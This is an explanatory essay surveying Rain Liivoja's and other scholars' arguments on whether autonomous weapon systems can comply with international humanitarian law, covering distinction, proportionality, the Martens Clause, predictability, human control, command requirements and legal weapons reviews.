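# Rain Liivoja on whether autonomous weapons can comply with international humanitarian law

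## Are autonomous weapons unlawful in themselves?

An autonomous weapon system (AWS) is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by a human operator. Navies have used some of these weapons for decades, and since 2013 governments and campaigners have argued over whether international law should ban them. They are already subject to international humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of armed conflict, which limits how wars are fought. Its main written rules on weapons and attacks are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions.

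Rain Liivoja, a law professor at the University of Queensland, writes on how these rules apply to new military technology. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes IHL, notes on its author page, *Rain Liivoja*, that he served on Estonia's delegation to the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), the UN forum in which states discuss AWS. The Trusted Autonomous Systems Defence Cooperative Research Centre funded his work on the ethics and law of such systems from 2019 to 2024, according to his university profile, *Professor Rain Liivoja*. He and three colleagues set out their basic position in an article on that centre's blog, with a note that the views were the authors' own.

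In that article, Liivoja, Eve Massingham, Tim McFarland and Simon McKenzie take their definition of an AWS from the US Department of Defense. The definition is broad enough to cover the Aegis Combat System, which warships use to track and shoot down incoming missiles and aircraft, and arguably the sea mine, which is set off by a passing ship. It does not depend on artificial intelligence or on how sophisticated the machine is. The GGE agreed on a longer wording in September 2026, confined to systems whose use results in loss of life, though Aurel Sari argues in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) that it leaves key questions open.

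### The rules on attacks

Anyone who attacks in war, with any weapon, has to follow three main rules.

The rule of distinction (Articles 48, 51 and 52 of Additional Protocol I) prohibits attackers from aiming at civilians or civilian objects. They may aim only at military objectives, which are enemy fighters and objects that contribute to the fighting, such as tanks or ammunition depots. Article 41 also protects soldiers who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to defend themselves.

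The proportionality rule (Articles 51(5)(b) and 57) forbids an attack if the attacker should expect it to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. IHL therefore tolerates some civilian deaths, even foreseen ones. The test depends on what the attacker could expect beforehand, so an unlucky result does not by itself prove a breach.

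Under Article 57, people who plan or decide on an attack must take precautions. They must do what is feasible to check that the target is military, choose weapons and methods that keep civilian harm low, and warn civilians where circumstances allow. They must call off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian.

Article 49 defines an attack as an act of violence in offence or defence, so the duties also bind a ship's captain who switches on a defensive system. Liivoja and his co-authors stress that these duties fall on people and states, not machines, and the GGE has accepted this. What a commander must do to meet them depends heavily on the place and the weapon.

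Breaking one of these rules makes an attack unlawful, but it does not make the weapon unlawful. A soldier who shoots a prisoner commits a crime even though the rifle is lawful. Other weapons are unlawful in themselves because their ordinary use could not comply with the law. The ICRC's commentary on the treaty gives bacteriological weapons as an example, because nobody can confine an infection to soldiers. So a lawyer has to ask separately whether a weapon is unlawful by nature and whether a particular use of it is unlawful. A claim that AWS "violate international law" may mean either, and the two require different evidence.

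### Why the class as a whole is not unlawful

Liivoja and colleagues find that no treaty bans AWS as a class, although the ban on anti-personnel landmines or the limits on booby-traps might cover a particular system. There was still no general ban at the end of 2026. In November, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the UN treaty under which the GGE meets, agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing themselves to binding rules, as the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Liivoja and colleagues take no position on whether states should adopt a ban. They argue that until states do, whether an AWS is lawful depends on the general rules that apply to every weapon.

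Three of those rules can make a weapon unlawful by nature:

- Article 35(2) prohibits weapons of a nature to cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering.
- Article 51(4) prohibits attacks with weapons that strike soldiers and civilians without distinction, either because users cannot direct them at a specific military objective or because users cannot limit their effects as the law requires.
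- Articles 35(3) and 55 prohibit weapons that their users intend or may expect to cause widespread, long-term and severe damage to the natural environment.

(Liivoja and his co-authors cite Article 35(3) for the rule on suffering. That is a slip: the rule is in 35(2), as Bruun, Bo and Goussac (2023), in *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, correctly have it.)

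Article 36 obliges states to check new weapons against these prohibitions, among other rules, in what lawyers call a legal review. The reviewer looks at the weapon's normal intended use, so far-fetched uses and freak accidents don't decide whether it is lawful. A germ weapon whose ordinary use would spread disease through a population is unlawful even if someone could release it over a remote garrison with no civilians for a hundred miles. Torpedoes remain lawful even if one malfunctions and sinks a ferry.

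A specific AWS can fail the test, just like any other weapon, and would then be unlawful however carefully a commander used it. But the whole class is unlawful only if every AWS, in its normal intended use, breaks at least one of the three prohibitions, so one lawful example is enough to refute that claim. Liivoja and colleagues offer Aegis, which crews use in settings where they have evidence about how it behaves. They also point to sea mines, whose high level of automation can be lawful at sea but might not be in a similar weapon on land.

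The argument is hard to fault as far as it goes. Two of the three prohibitions have little to do with autonomy, because whether a weapon causes needless suffering or ruins a forest depends mostly on its payload. A bullet makes the same wound whether a person or a program chose when to fire. Autonomy matters mainly for the remaining prohibition, on indiscriminate weapons. The argument's conclusion is also modest, since a state that wants to know whether it may buy a particular armed drone learns only that the purchase is not automatically ruled out.

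### The Martens Clause

Another argument for a blanket prohibition relies on the Martens clause instead of the three rules. The clause, named after the Russian diplomat Fyodor Martens, has appeared in treaties on the law of war since 1899. Under its modern version, in Article 1(2) of Additional Protocol I, people in cases that no treaty covers keep the protection of established custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". The argument is that machines that choose whom to kill are unlawful if they offend humanity or conscience, even though no treaty mentions them.

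Liivoja and his co-authors devote only two or three sentences to the clause. They acknowledge considerable disagreement about what it means. They think it has had limited relevance to weapons since 1977, because states then filled the gap it was meant to cover by writing the general rules on weapons into the Additional Protocols.

Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic gave the fullest reply to this line of thought in *Heed the Call* (2018). The report argues that the gap remains because existing IHL covers fully autonomous weapons "only in general terms" and the drafters of the Geneva Conventions could not have pictured a machine deciding for itself when to use force. The history of the Martens Clause gives this reading some support. In 1949 the clause sat in the articles on what happens when a state leaves the Geneva Conventions. In 1977 states moved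 it to the opening article of Additional Protocol I, among the general principles, in the same treaty that codified the weapons rules. It would be odd for them to make the clause more prominent if codification had made it irrelevant to weapons. The ICRC's commentary explains that they moved it partly because no codification can be complete, and partly so that the principles would apply regardless of later developments in technology. The International Court of Justice has likewise called the clause an effective means of dealing with rapid change in military technology.

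Human Rights Watch argues that AWS fail on both counts. It says that humane treatment requires compassion and judgment, which machines lack, and that a machine that kills by algorithm reduces its victim to an object. It cites opinion polls, open letters and the positions of governments as evidence of public conscience. That evidence is uneven. In a 2013 survey by the political scientist Charli Carpenter, 55 per cent of Americans opposed the trend towards such weapons, which is hardly a moral consensus. By July 2018, 26 states supported a pre-emptive ban.

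Even among those who accept all this, lawyers disagree about the clause's legal force. Some treat it as a reminder that customary law still applies where treaties are silent. Human Rights Watch fairly objects that this reading makes the words about humanity and conscience redundant. Others treat the clause as a separate source of law, so that a weapon that offends conscience is unlawful for that reason alone. The Italian jurist Antonio Cassese took a middle position and used the clause as a guide for interpreting doubtful rules. When Bruun and her co-authors gathered 27 legal experts in Stockholm in November 2022, they found no common understanding of what the clause means for AWS.

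The precedent that Human Rights Watch relies on most is the blinding laser, which states banned in 1995, before any army had used it widely, after a campaign that appealed heavily to humanity and conscience. If "limited relevance" means that the clause no longer matters to weapons, the ban shows that Liivoja and colleagues are too dismissive. But it is also a problem for the stronger claim that the clause already makes AWS unlawful, because states outlawed blinding lasers by negotiating a new protocol to the CCW. The ICRC, in a conclusion that Human Rights Watch quotes, says that concerns of this kind have "triggered the negotiation of specific treaties". The clause looks more persuasive as a reason to make new law than as proof that AWS violate existing law.

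The two sides are also talking about different weapons. Human Rights Watch means systems that select and engage targets without meaningful human control, a standard with no agreed definition, and in 2018 it wrote that these systems did not yet exist. Liivoja and his co-authors mean anything that picks its targets once switched on, including systems that warships already carry, such as Aegis. A person could consistently think that Aegis is lawful and that a machine that seeks out and attacks people in a city offends humanity.

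### Weapons that cannot tell soldiers from civilians

The more common objection is that machines cannot reliably tell lawful targets from unlawful ones, and so are indiscriminate by nature. Nathan Wood, who studies the ethics and law of war at the Hamburg University of Technology, answered it in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2026). Wood argues that the principle of distinction regulates how people use weapons and has little to do with the weapons themselves. Bombs cannot tell soldiers from civilians either, and nobody concludes from this that all bombs are illegal.

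Wood adds that many AWS have an easier task than critics suppose. Most of those in service or in development attack equipment, and a missile that homes in on radar signals only has to recognise a signal. (It may still hit a civilian radar station, which is a reason to know what is in the area before launching it.) Wood also disputes the critics' claim that a machine would have to read a soldier's mind to recognise surrender, because Article 41 protects a person who "clearly expresses" an intention to surrender. Some existing systems can recognise visible signs of surrender such as raised hands and white flags.

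In Wood's main example, a harder case, an enemy command centre stands in a city with five to ten civilian staff inside, and the attacker may lawfully accept up to twenty civilian deaths. A guided bomb would kill everyone in the building. A small armed drone would kill all the soldiers and three to five of the civilians, because its software sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone for a pistol. Wood concludes that sending the drone is lawful and that dropping the bomb would not be, since the duty of precautions requires the less harmful means. The obvious objection is that the drone aims at the civilians it kills, whereas the bomb kills them because they are near a target. Wood replies that an attack is an act, that only people act, and that the commander directed the drone at the command centre.

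Wood's article supports Liivoja and colleagues' main point that limited ability to discriminate does not make every AWS unlawful, though it goes further than they do in some places and less far in others. Wood's formula about uses and weapons is too simple because, as Wood concedes, Article 51(4) also covers means of combat that users cannot direct at a specific military objective. Liivoja and his co-authors clearly acknowledge that category. Wood also discusses only existing and near-future systems, and only distinction, so the article does not help settle the argument about the Martens Clause.

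The example is also an easy case because the target is a single building. Many AWS attack whatever matches a profile, such as the shape or sound of a tank. The experts in Stockholm disagreed about whether a class of objects can count as a "specific military objective". Some thought it could. Others noted that Article 51(5)(a) forbids treating several separate objectives as one, which might rule out an AWS programmed to attack multiple distinct targets on the same mission. If that stricter view prevailed, far more AWS could be unlawful than Liivoja and colleagues suggest. But the article's wording counts against so broad a result, because it concerns bombardment of towns and other places with a similar concentration of civilians, and a sea mine or missile defence system far from shore operates away from such places.

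The experts agreed more about the extremes. They accepted that a system which "targets everything that moves" would be indiscriminate by nature. Several said the same of weapons that keep learning after deployment, because nobody could assess in advance what they would do. A few answered that such learning might make a weapon more reliable if the state tested and reviewed it first. Most wanted more attention to how people use AWS than to the design alone.

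Liivoja and his co-authors write that some AWS may be so hard to predict that no user could ever be confident enough of the outcome to attack lawfully. Such a weapon might pass every test of its nature and still have no lawful use. They think it is difficult to tell which systems have this problem without examining each one.

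## When does an attack with an autonomous weapon comply with the law?

According to Liivoja and colleagues, the legality of an attack with an autonomous weapon depends on what the person launching the weapon can reasonably expect it to do. In the simplest attacks, such as stabbing an enemy with a bayonet or shooting one at close range, the soldier can see who the target is, so distinction and proportionality cause little difficulty. Most modern attackers rely on technology to produce the result they intend. The law allows this, including with autonomous weapons, provided the attackers have good grounds to expect a lawful result.

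The user has those grounds only if they know the weapon, the task and the environment. A commander who understands a drone's software perfectly but knows nothing about the village below cannot predict what the drone will hit.

No rule of IHL expressly requires a weapon to be reliable or its user to understand how it works. In *Principles of Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence and Applicable International Law*, a policy note for a commission that the Dutch government launched, Liivoja (2025) argues that the duty of precautions nonetheless presupposes considerable reliability and understanding. Article 57(1) obliges soldiers to take constant care to spare civilians, and they cannot do that without knowing what a system can and cannot do, although they do not need to know the physics of projectiles. Planners also cannot choose the weapon that keeps civilian harm low if nobody can predict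 what one of the options will do.

### How sure the commander has to be

IHL has never specified how confident a commander must be that a weapon will behave lawfully. Lawyers judge proportionality by asking whether a "reasonable military commander", with the information available at the time, would have expected excessive civilian harm. Liivoja and colleagues suggest using the same standard for an AWS, by asking whether such a commander would have trusted the weapon to behave lawfully in that place.

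In their example, a commander fires a tried and tested artillery round at a verified military target, well away from any civilians, but the round misfires and kills civilians. The commander is not responsible for those deaths, because nothing known beforehand gave reason to expect them.

A rule requiring certainty would make every weapon unlawful, including artillery rounds, because all weapons sometimes fail. Several states have said that courts should judge military decisions on the information reasonably available when they were made. The committee that reviewed NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia for the war crimes prosecutor accepted that there would be "room for argument in close cases".

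Liivoja and his co-authors are right to say only that the standard would "arguably" apply here, because commanders have long experience of weighing civilian harm against military advantage but much less of predicting how software will behave. The facts of the artillery example are also very favourable. A shell's failure rate is probably much the same in a desert as in a suburb, whereas an AWS reacts to what its sensors pick up, so its error rate can change with the surroundings. Good test results in one place therefore justify less confidence about how an AWS will perform in another than they would for a shell.

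They concede that, for some AWS, users may never have enough confidence. Liivoja writes in the 2025 note that if a weapon behaves unexpectedly and nobody can switch it off, a lawyer could even say that users cannot limit its effects, which would make it indiscriminate by nature under Article 51(4)(c).

### One weapon in three places

Liivoja and colleagues illustrate their approach with a land-based AWS that identifies and attacks armed vehicles. It has passed its legal review, and the commander understands what it can do. It cannot clearly identify people. They consider it in three places:

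- In a zone that troops have secured and patrol to keep civilians out, they call its use "legally unproblematic and operationally valuable".
- In farmland with a heavy military presence, where farmers routinely carry guns against predatory animals, the commander might be able to use it with settings that take account of the farmers.
- In a dense city with high rates of unrest and crime, it would put civilians at significant risk and its use would be legally problematic.

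To see how much the place matters, suppose each area contains 10 military vehicles, and the system detects and attacks 95 per cent of them but mistakes 1 per cent of civilian vehicles for military ones. These figures are illustrative and do not come from Liivoja and his co-authors.

| Place | Civilian vehicles present | Expected military vehicles attacked | Expected civilian vehicles attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
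| Secured zone | 0 | 9.5 | 0 |
| Farmland | 40 | 9.5 | 0.4 |
| Dense city | 1,000 | 9.5 | 10 |

The software and its error rate are the same in every row, but in the city the system would attack slightly more civilian vehicles than military ones. The farmland figure is an average. If the errors are independent, the system has about a one in three chance (1 − 0.99⁴⁰) of attacking at least one civilian vehicle there.

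The system's error rate is probably higher in the farmland, because a farmer with a rifle in the truck looks more like a target than a commuter does. If the rate there is 10 per cent, the expected number of wrongful engagements rises to 4. The commander could restrict the system to attacking vehicles with mounted heavy weapons. If that cut the error rate to 0.1 per cent and the detection rate to 80 per cent, the system would attack 8 military vehicles and 0.04 civilian ones on average.

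None of these figures gives a legal threshold, because IHL does not set an acceptable error rate. A count of vehicles also omits how many people are inside them and what the attack would achieve. An attack with an expected 0.4 wrongful engagements could be unlawful if a soldier could feasibly have checked each target first. Lawyers could also disagree about which rule covers the errors. Proportionality concerns incidental harm, and harm to a farmer's truck that the system has selected as its target is not obviously incidental.

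Even the secured zone is not entirely "unproblematic". Keeping civilians out does not protect enemy soldiers who climb out of a damaged vehicle with their hands up, and this system cannot clearly identify people. Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina (2026) raise the same issue in *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis of LAWS*, where they imagine an assault on mountain trenches hours from the nearest settlement. They ask whether the weapon could recognise soldiers who are out of the fight, and whether fog would prevent this. In the armed-vehicle example, the commander would need some other way to protect people who surrender, such as a setting that stops the attack once a vehicle is disabled.

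### A convoy in civilian traffic

The compendium is a set of invented battles that the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) published in July 2026 to help states test their views of the law. UNIDIR's researchers consulted Liivoja, among other experts. The compendium contains no legal conclusions, but one of its cases is harder than anything in the armed-vehicle example.

In the scenario, a state called Alpha wants to destroy an enemy supply convoy before it reaches the front. The convoy has two armoured escorts, two military cargo trucks and an unknown number of commercial vehicles. One of the commercial vehicles carries special munitions or air defence parts, but Alpha does not know which. Civilian traffic uses the same road and sometimes merges with the convoy. The best place to attack is a bridge over a canal. Cloud will make Alpha's sensors less effective within the hour, and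 if Alpha waits, the convoy may disperse into a more populated area. Alpha's forces may attack only vehicles they have positively identified as military.

On Liivoja and colleagues' approach, an AWS that reliably recognises armoured vehicles might be lawful against the escorts, if the blast would not cause excessive harm to the traffic around them. Better software alone would not solve the problem of identifying the vehicle with the munitions, because Alpha's own intelligence staff do not know which one it is. If they guessed, the weapon could do exactly what its user expected and still destroy a truck carrying vegetables. The law requires the attacker to do what is feasible to verify the target, as well as to have confidence in the weapon.

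Persi Paoli and colleagues also ask whether an AWS could be used lawfully at least as reliably as a non-autonomous system serving the same purpose. A pilot watching through a drone's camera would face the same cloud and lookalike trucks, but could wait for a clearer view or ask for more intelligence. If waiting or asking were feasible and likely to save civilians, the duty of precautions would favour using the drone.

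### Can "predictable" be a legal standard?

If lawful use depends on foresight, an obvious proposal is a treaty requirement that AWS be predictable. Liivoja examines this idea in "Predictability in the Governance of Autonomous Weapon Systems", a 2026 paper posted on the research archive SSRN and forthcoming in the *Australian Army Journal*. Legal Theory Blog's *Liivoja on Predictability in the Governance of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) gives the abstract.

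An AWS responds to its surroundings, so the user does not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where. Liivoja calls this the "predictability problem", and the paper surveys competing conceptions of the term. Limiting the weapon's task, area and running time makes the consequences easier to foresee but doesn't remove the uncertainty. Wendell Wallach, an ethicist of technology, argued in IEET's *Predictability and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2016) that only the laws of physics are absolutely predictable and that everything else is predictable to some degree.

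Liivoja's survey distinguishes between technical and operational predictability. Technical predictability usually refers to whether a system performs as it did in testing, and operational predictability to whether people can anticipate what it will do on a mission. A system can be predictable in the first sense but not the second. For example, engineers might know that the armed-vehicle system misidentifies 1 per cent of civilian vehicles, while the commander does not know how many civilian vehicles will drive through the area that afternoon.

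Liivoja then traces how the GGE turned predictability from a descriptive technical term into a possible standard for governing weapons. The group repeatedly considered requiring AWS to be "adequately predictable" but failed to agree on it. The disagreement is partly about the adverb. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair explained in one session that a new draft dropped "adequate" because the word was ambiguous, and now required a weapon's effects, as well as its operation, to be predictable. In a 2026 session, according to another United Nations transcript, a delegation said that what mattered was for a system to be "sufficiently or adequately predictable and explainable" to inform human judgement. Without the adverb, no weapon could meet the requirement if it were read strictly, but keeping the adverb means states still have to settle how much predictability is enough.

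National policies on military AI largely avoid the term "predictability". In 2025, Liivoja compared sets of principles from the United States, Britain, Singapore, NATO and several international processes, and found that none listed predictability as a separate principle. He thought they probably treated it as part of reliability.

The 2026 paper notes in favour of a predictability standard that it has a basis in existing IHL and that engineers can assess it. It notes against the standard that the term is open-ended, that criteria are difficult to set in advance, and that predictability overlaps with reliability, traceability and explainability. Armed forces also benefit from being unpredictable to the enemy. (A workable rule would presumably have to say who needs to be able to predict the weapon.) Liivoja concludes that any future instrument should spell out what predictability requires in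 substance rather than use the word without defining it.

That conclusion is sensible, but it leaves the hardest drafting to others. If "adequately predictable" means predictable enough for the user to obey the law, it adds little to the approach Liivoja and his co-authors had already set out. A maximum error rate in specified conditions would add something, but the armed-vehicle example shows why a single figure would be a poor guide, since a 1 per cent error rate that might be tolerable in farmland would be disastrous in a city.

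### Systems too opaque to foresee

Mary Ellen O'Connell, an international lawyer at the University of Notre Dame, thinks the necessary foresight is impossible for weapons that learn. In *Banning Autonomous Weapons*, she describes such programs as black boxes whose decisions even the most advanced computer scientists cannot foresee. The best way to understand them at present is to observe their results, which with a weapon means watching whom it kills. A programmer might specify members of ISIS as targets, and the system might then learn to attack anti-government protesters in Iran, because much of the data that describes ISIS also fits the protesters as the Iranian government portrays them. She considers the potential for indiscriminate killing a ground for banning the weapons.

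Liivoja's work answers much of the objection that no one can explain an opaque system's decisions. The law requires users to understand a weapon's effects, and they can often learn these from tests without being able to explain each decision. If a system correctly rejected 9,990 of 10,000 civilian trucks as targets in realistic trials, a commander would have useful evidence even if no engineer could explain the ten failures. *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* proposes asking whether a system is reliable for a particular task in the hands of a particular user, rather than in general. An opaque system might be reliable enough for attacking warships in open water but not for attacking gunmen in a market.

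O'Connell also describes a narrower class of weapon than Liivoja and his co-authors do. Her weapons can roam without regard to time or place, and their learning can override their programmers' limits. Many systems stop learning before deployment, so they may be opaque without changing during use. If a weapon does rewrite its own limits in the field, the two sides largely agree about the legal result, because no reasonable commander could be confident in such a weapon.

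But the reply is weaker for modern AI than for the systems Liivoja and his co-authors use as evidence. Their article dates from September 2020, according to a University of Queensland publication list, and their main example is Aegis, which has a long record at sea. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) notes that governance models for conventional autonomous weapons, which typically follow fixed rules and do not adapt, were not designed for problems such as opacity. When engineers cannot explain why a system errs, they also find it harder to predict where it will err next. A commander should therefore be slower to rely on tests done elsewhere, especially against an enemy trying to fool the sensors.

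Recent fighting in Ukraine shows why predictability alone does not make an attack lawful. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes an attack near Bakhmut about two years earlier, in which a swarm of ten autonomous drones killed at least two combatants. The drones' maker, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, said of the selected area, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead". Even a prediction this confident supports a lawful attack only if the user also has good reason to believe that everyone in the area is a lawful target.

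### Judging proportionality in advance

Other critics accept that a machine might learn to recognise a tank but say that it could never apply the proportionality rule. The rule requires weighing civilian lives against military advantage, and there is no common unit for the two. These critics think a person has to make that value judgement at the time of the attack, when the facts are known. O’Connell writes that even if engineers solved the black box problem, the lack of a human conscience would remain an "insurmountable barrier". She favours the conditions for human oversight proposed by the computer scientist Noel Sharkey, under which a person must be fully aware of the specific attack, be able to perceive unexpected changes, have time to deliberate and be able to call the attack off. She accepts that these conditions amount to a ban on autonomous systems.

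The main reply is that the commander makes the judgement before launching the weapon. The proportionality test concerns the harm expected beforehand, so the machine does not have to weigh anything. An artillery crew likewise judges proportionality before firing and cannot recall the shell. In the 2025 note, Liivoja rejects the idea that human involvement is mainly a matter of a "real-time trigger-puller", because people also exercise control when they design a system and decide how to deploy it. He quotes his co-author Tim McFarland, who argues that IHL demands a high level of control over force but does not specify how much a human must intervene in a weapon's operation.

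However, a shell lands within minutes, while an AWS might search for targets for days, so the commander's judgement can go out of date. Suppose the farmland had 40 civilian vehicles when the commander launched the armed-vehicle system, and a market the next morning raises that to 400. At a 1 per cent error rate, the expected number of wrongful engagements rises from 0.4 to 4, and nobody has judged whether the military advantage justifies that. The advantage can change too, for example if the enemy withdraws its best equipment overnight.

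The duty to call off an attack also applies when it becomes apparent that the civilian harm would be excessive. Liivoja acknowledges that this duty is difficult to meet with a system that runs for a long time, behaves unexpectedly and cannot be deactivated. Commanders can reduce the problem by keeping the mission short and the area small, or by keeping a communications link so that someone can stop the attack. They can also program conditions for breaking off the attack, such as the appearance of more than a certain number of civilian vehicles. The commander would then make the value judgement in advance, and the software would check whether the condition is met.

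Another of the compendium's scenarios shows the limits of this reply. Alpha wants to protect a road through contested territory and could use an AWS that patrols the whole route and attacks enemy infantry who threaten it. Civilian cars still use the road, and in the worst version of the scenario, armed people look no different from civilians. Persi Paoli and colleagues ask what could ensure that the proportionality assessment remains valid immediately before each strike. With good surveillance, a commander might be able to judge that it will remain valid for the next ten minutes on a quiet stretch of the road. It is hard to see how anyone could judge that for the next week, so a patrol of that length would need people who could keep reassessing the situation and stop the weapon in time.

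## Who must make sure the law is followed, and how?

Liivoja and colleagues stress that the duties of IHL fall on people and states. An AWS therefore has no legal duties of its own. The University of Queensland's *Holding autonomy to account* points out that machines are not legal entities, so a drone, like a rifle, cannot break the law.

If only people have to apply the rules on distinction and proportionality, lawyers need to find out whether people can do so while relying on an autonomous weapon. Critics often ask instead whether a machine could ever apply those rules itself.

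People with a legal duty do not have to carry out every step themselves. A commander who must verify a target usually relies on a radar picture or an analyst's report, and has to judge whether it is good enough. Relying on software is similar, except that analysts have legal duties too and software does not, so replacing analysts with software leaves fewer people who must answer for mistakes.

Lawyers disagree about how much of the work people may hand over to machines. Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, argues that Article 57 prescribes an analysis but does not require human judgement in targeting decisions, and that future weapons might do the analysis at least as well as people. Jensen quotes the ICRC's opposing view that combatants must make these judgements in context and that AI systems must be designed to enable them to. Article 57 addresses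 "those who plan or decide upon an attack", who are people, but it does not say that they must judge each target separately. Liivoja and colleagues expect users to understand the weapon and judge whether to use it in a particular place, so they do not go as far as Jensen.

### Meaningful human control

Many states and campaigners start by asking how much control a person has over the weapon. According to the Asser Institute's *Legal Questions Related to the Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the proposed standard of meaningful human control requires an operator to be aware enough of the situation to make an informed decision. People disagree about whether the operator must control the weapon as a whole, the functions that select and engage targets, or each attack. It is also unclear whether the operator only needs to be able to veto attacks or must approve the target and fire.

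An operator who approves every attack can still break the law. Suppose a drone proposes targets and a soldier approves each one after looking at a blurred outline for five seconds. If the soldier could feasibly have sent a second drone for a closer look, the approval does not satisfy the duty to verify targets.

The crew of a warship far from any shipping lane or flight path might switch a defensive system to automatic because missiles arrive too fast for anyone to approve each shot. The crew may still comply with IHL because they have good reason to expect the system to hit only missiles. They control the system as a whole but not each engagement, so whether their control is "meaningful" depends on whose version of the standard applies.

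Supporters of the standard would reply that an operator with five seconds and a blurred picture does not have meaningful control. That is fair, but they then need a test for what counts as meaningful. Testing whether the operator can comply with IHL gives much the same result as Liivoja and colleagues' approach. A stricter test, such as one that demands a human decision about each person killed, adds a requirement that states have not agreed is part of IHL.

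### Ships and aircraft that need a commander

Some rules require a person in charge, however capable the machine is. Under Article 29 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a warship must be commanded by a commissioned officer and have a crew under military discipline. Customary law has a similar rule for military aircraft, set out in Article XIV of the 1923 Hague Rules of Aerial Warfare, but an aircraft's commander may also be an enlisted member of the forces.

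These definitions determine what a state may do with the craft. The Lieber Institute's *New Edition of The Commander's Handbook on the Law of Naval Operations* explains that states abolished privateering, the licensing of private ships to attack enemy trade, in 1856, and that only warships may now exercise belligerent rights at sea. Those rights include attacking the enemy and stopping neutral merchant ships to search them. The officer's commission showed that the ship acted with a state's authority, according to the Lieber Institute's *Vessels of War*. If nobody commands an uncrewed vessel in the legal sense, a navy cannot lawfully use it to exercise these rights, even if its software never makes a mistake.

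Massingham, McKenzie and Liivoja (2020) argue in *Command in the Age of Autonomy* that the commander does not have to be aboard, since senior officers are almost always far from many of the units they command. In the researchers' view, remote-controlled craft pose no great difficulty, and craft that only follow a program written by military personnel arguably pose none. Australia, New Zealand and Denmark already counted "preprogrammed" or "automated" craft as military aircraft, but their definitions set no apparent limit on autonomy. States did not seem to have extended the definition of a warship in the same way. The article leaves open whether a craft that learns from its surroundings remains under command.

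Liivoja, Massingham and McKenzie (2022), in *The Legal Requirement for Command and the Future of Autonomous Military Platforms*, apply the standard method for interpreting treaties to the phrase "under the command". They find that armed forces understand its ordinary meaning in various ways and that the context and purpose of the treaties do not settle the matter, so they turn to the drafting history and to what states have done since. They conclude that a commander does not have to oversee every decision directly, and that the test is whether the system is fulfilling the commander's intent.

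If an officer sends an uncrewed vessel to track enemy submarines in a strait, and it operates out of contact for two weeks, on this test it stays under command while it does what the officer sent it to do. A single error presumably would not change that, just as one disobedient sailor does not leave a ship without a commander. But if the vessel's behaviour had no reliable connection to its orders, nobody could sensibly say the officer commanded it. The test therefore also depends on foresight, because officers cannot expect a system to carry out their intent if they have no idea what it will do.

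In *Unmanned Maritime Systems and Warships*, Takeo Imura, a legal adviser to Japan's navy, quotes the 2022 article's view that commanders need not make every decision, but concludes that vessels with humans "out of the loop" do not qualify as warships. Imura thinks a commander must be aware of the operations under their command. The international lawyer Natalie Klein, in The Strategist's *How should the law treat underwater maritime autonomous vehicles?*, also finds the requirements for a commander and a crew "problematic" for fully autonomous vessels.

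Requiring a commander to know at all times what a vessel is doing seems too strict. An admiral may not know for days what a submarine under radio silence is doing, yet still commands it. But the submarine has a captain aboard who does know, and an uncrewed vessel has no such person. The case for autonomous warships is therefore weaker than the case for autonomous military aircraft, since some states at least include automated aircraft in their definitions.

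The command rule also doesn't cover sea mines or homing missiles, which are not ships or aircraft and need no commander of their own. Even a vessel that is properly under command can carry out an unlawful attack.

### How a state reviews a weapon

The state must review whether a new weapon is lawful before any commander receives it. When governments drafted Additional Protocol I, some proposed an international body to assess new weapons, but the idea won little support. Article 36 instead leaves the reviews to each state, as Netta Goussac and Liivoja recount in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025).

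The treaty does not prescribe a procedure. Sanders and Copeland (2020), in *Developing an approach to the legal review of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, note that few states have an established practice and that there are no standard methods. A thorough review of an AWS would go roughly like this:

1. Officials decide whether the system needs a review. Article 36 covers a new "weapon, means or method of warfare", which includes an armed drone but may not include an unarmed surveillance vessel. Goussac and Liivoja favour looking at what the system does and reviewing any function that international law regulates.
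2. Reviewers establish how the forces will normally use the weapon, and collect test results, often from the manufacturer.
3. They check the weapon against treaties that ban particular weapons and against the general prohibitions on weapons that are unlawful by nature.
4. If it passes, they work out where, against which targets and with which settings the forces could use it lawfully.
5. They advise whoever decides on the purchase. Goussac and Liivoja think a finding that the normal use is unlawful should override any advice in favour of the weapon. If the finding is that the use is lawful, the decision-maker can still reject the weapon on ethical or practical grounds.
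6. When the weapon or its use changes, they decide whether it needs another review.

The fourth step matters most for AWS, because whether they are lawful depends heavily on where people use them. For the armed-vehicle system, reviewers might require special settings in farmland and rule out use in cities. A reviewer who only calls the system "lawful" gives the commander little guidance. Buchan (2026) argues that reviews should help tell commanders how they can lawfully use complex technology such as AI.

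### Why autonomy makes reviews harder

Like commanders, reviewers have trouble predicting what opaque software will do in a new place. Goussac and Liivoja (2026), in *Legal Reviews of Military AI*, warn that an enemy may also tamper with its training data. Reviewers also have to consider other law, such as human rights law, which may apply if a state uses the system outside an armed conflict.

Developers also keep changing the software. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge* describes a scenario in which an enemy puts tyres on its tanks and the attacker's sensors stop recognising them. The attacker then updates the software, perhaps within hours. It is unclear when such a change requires a new legal review.

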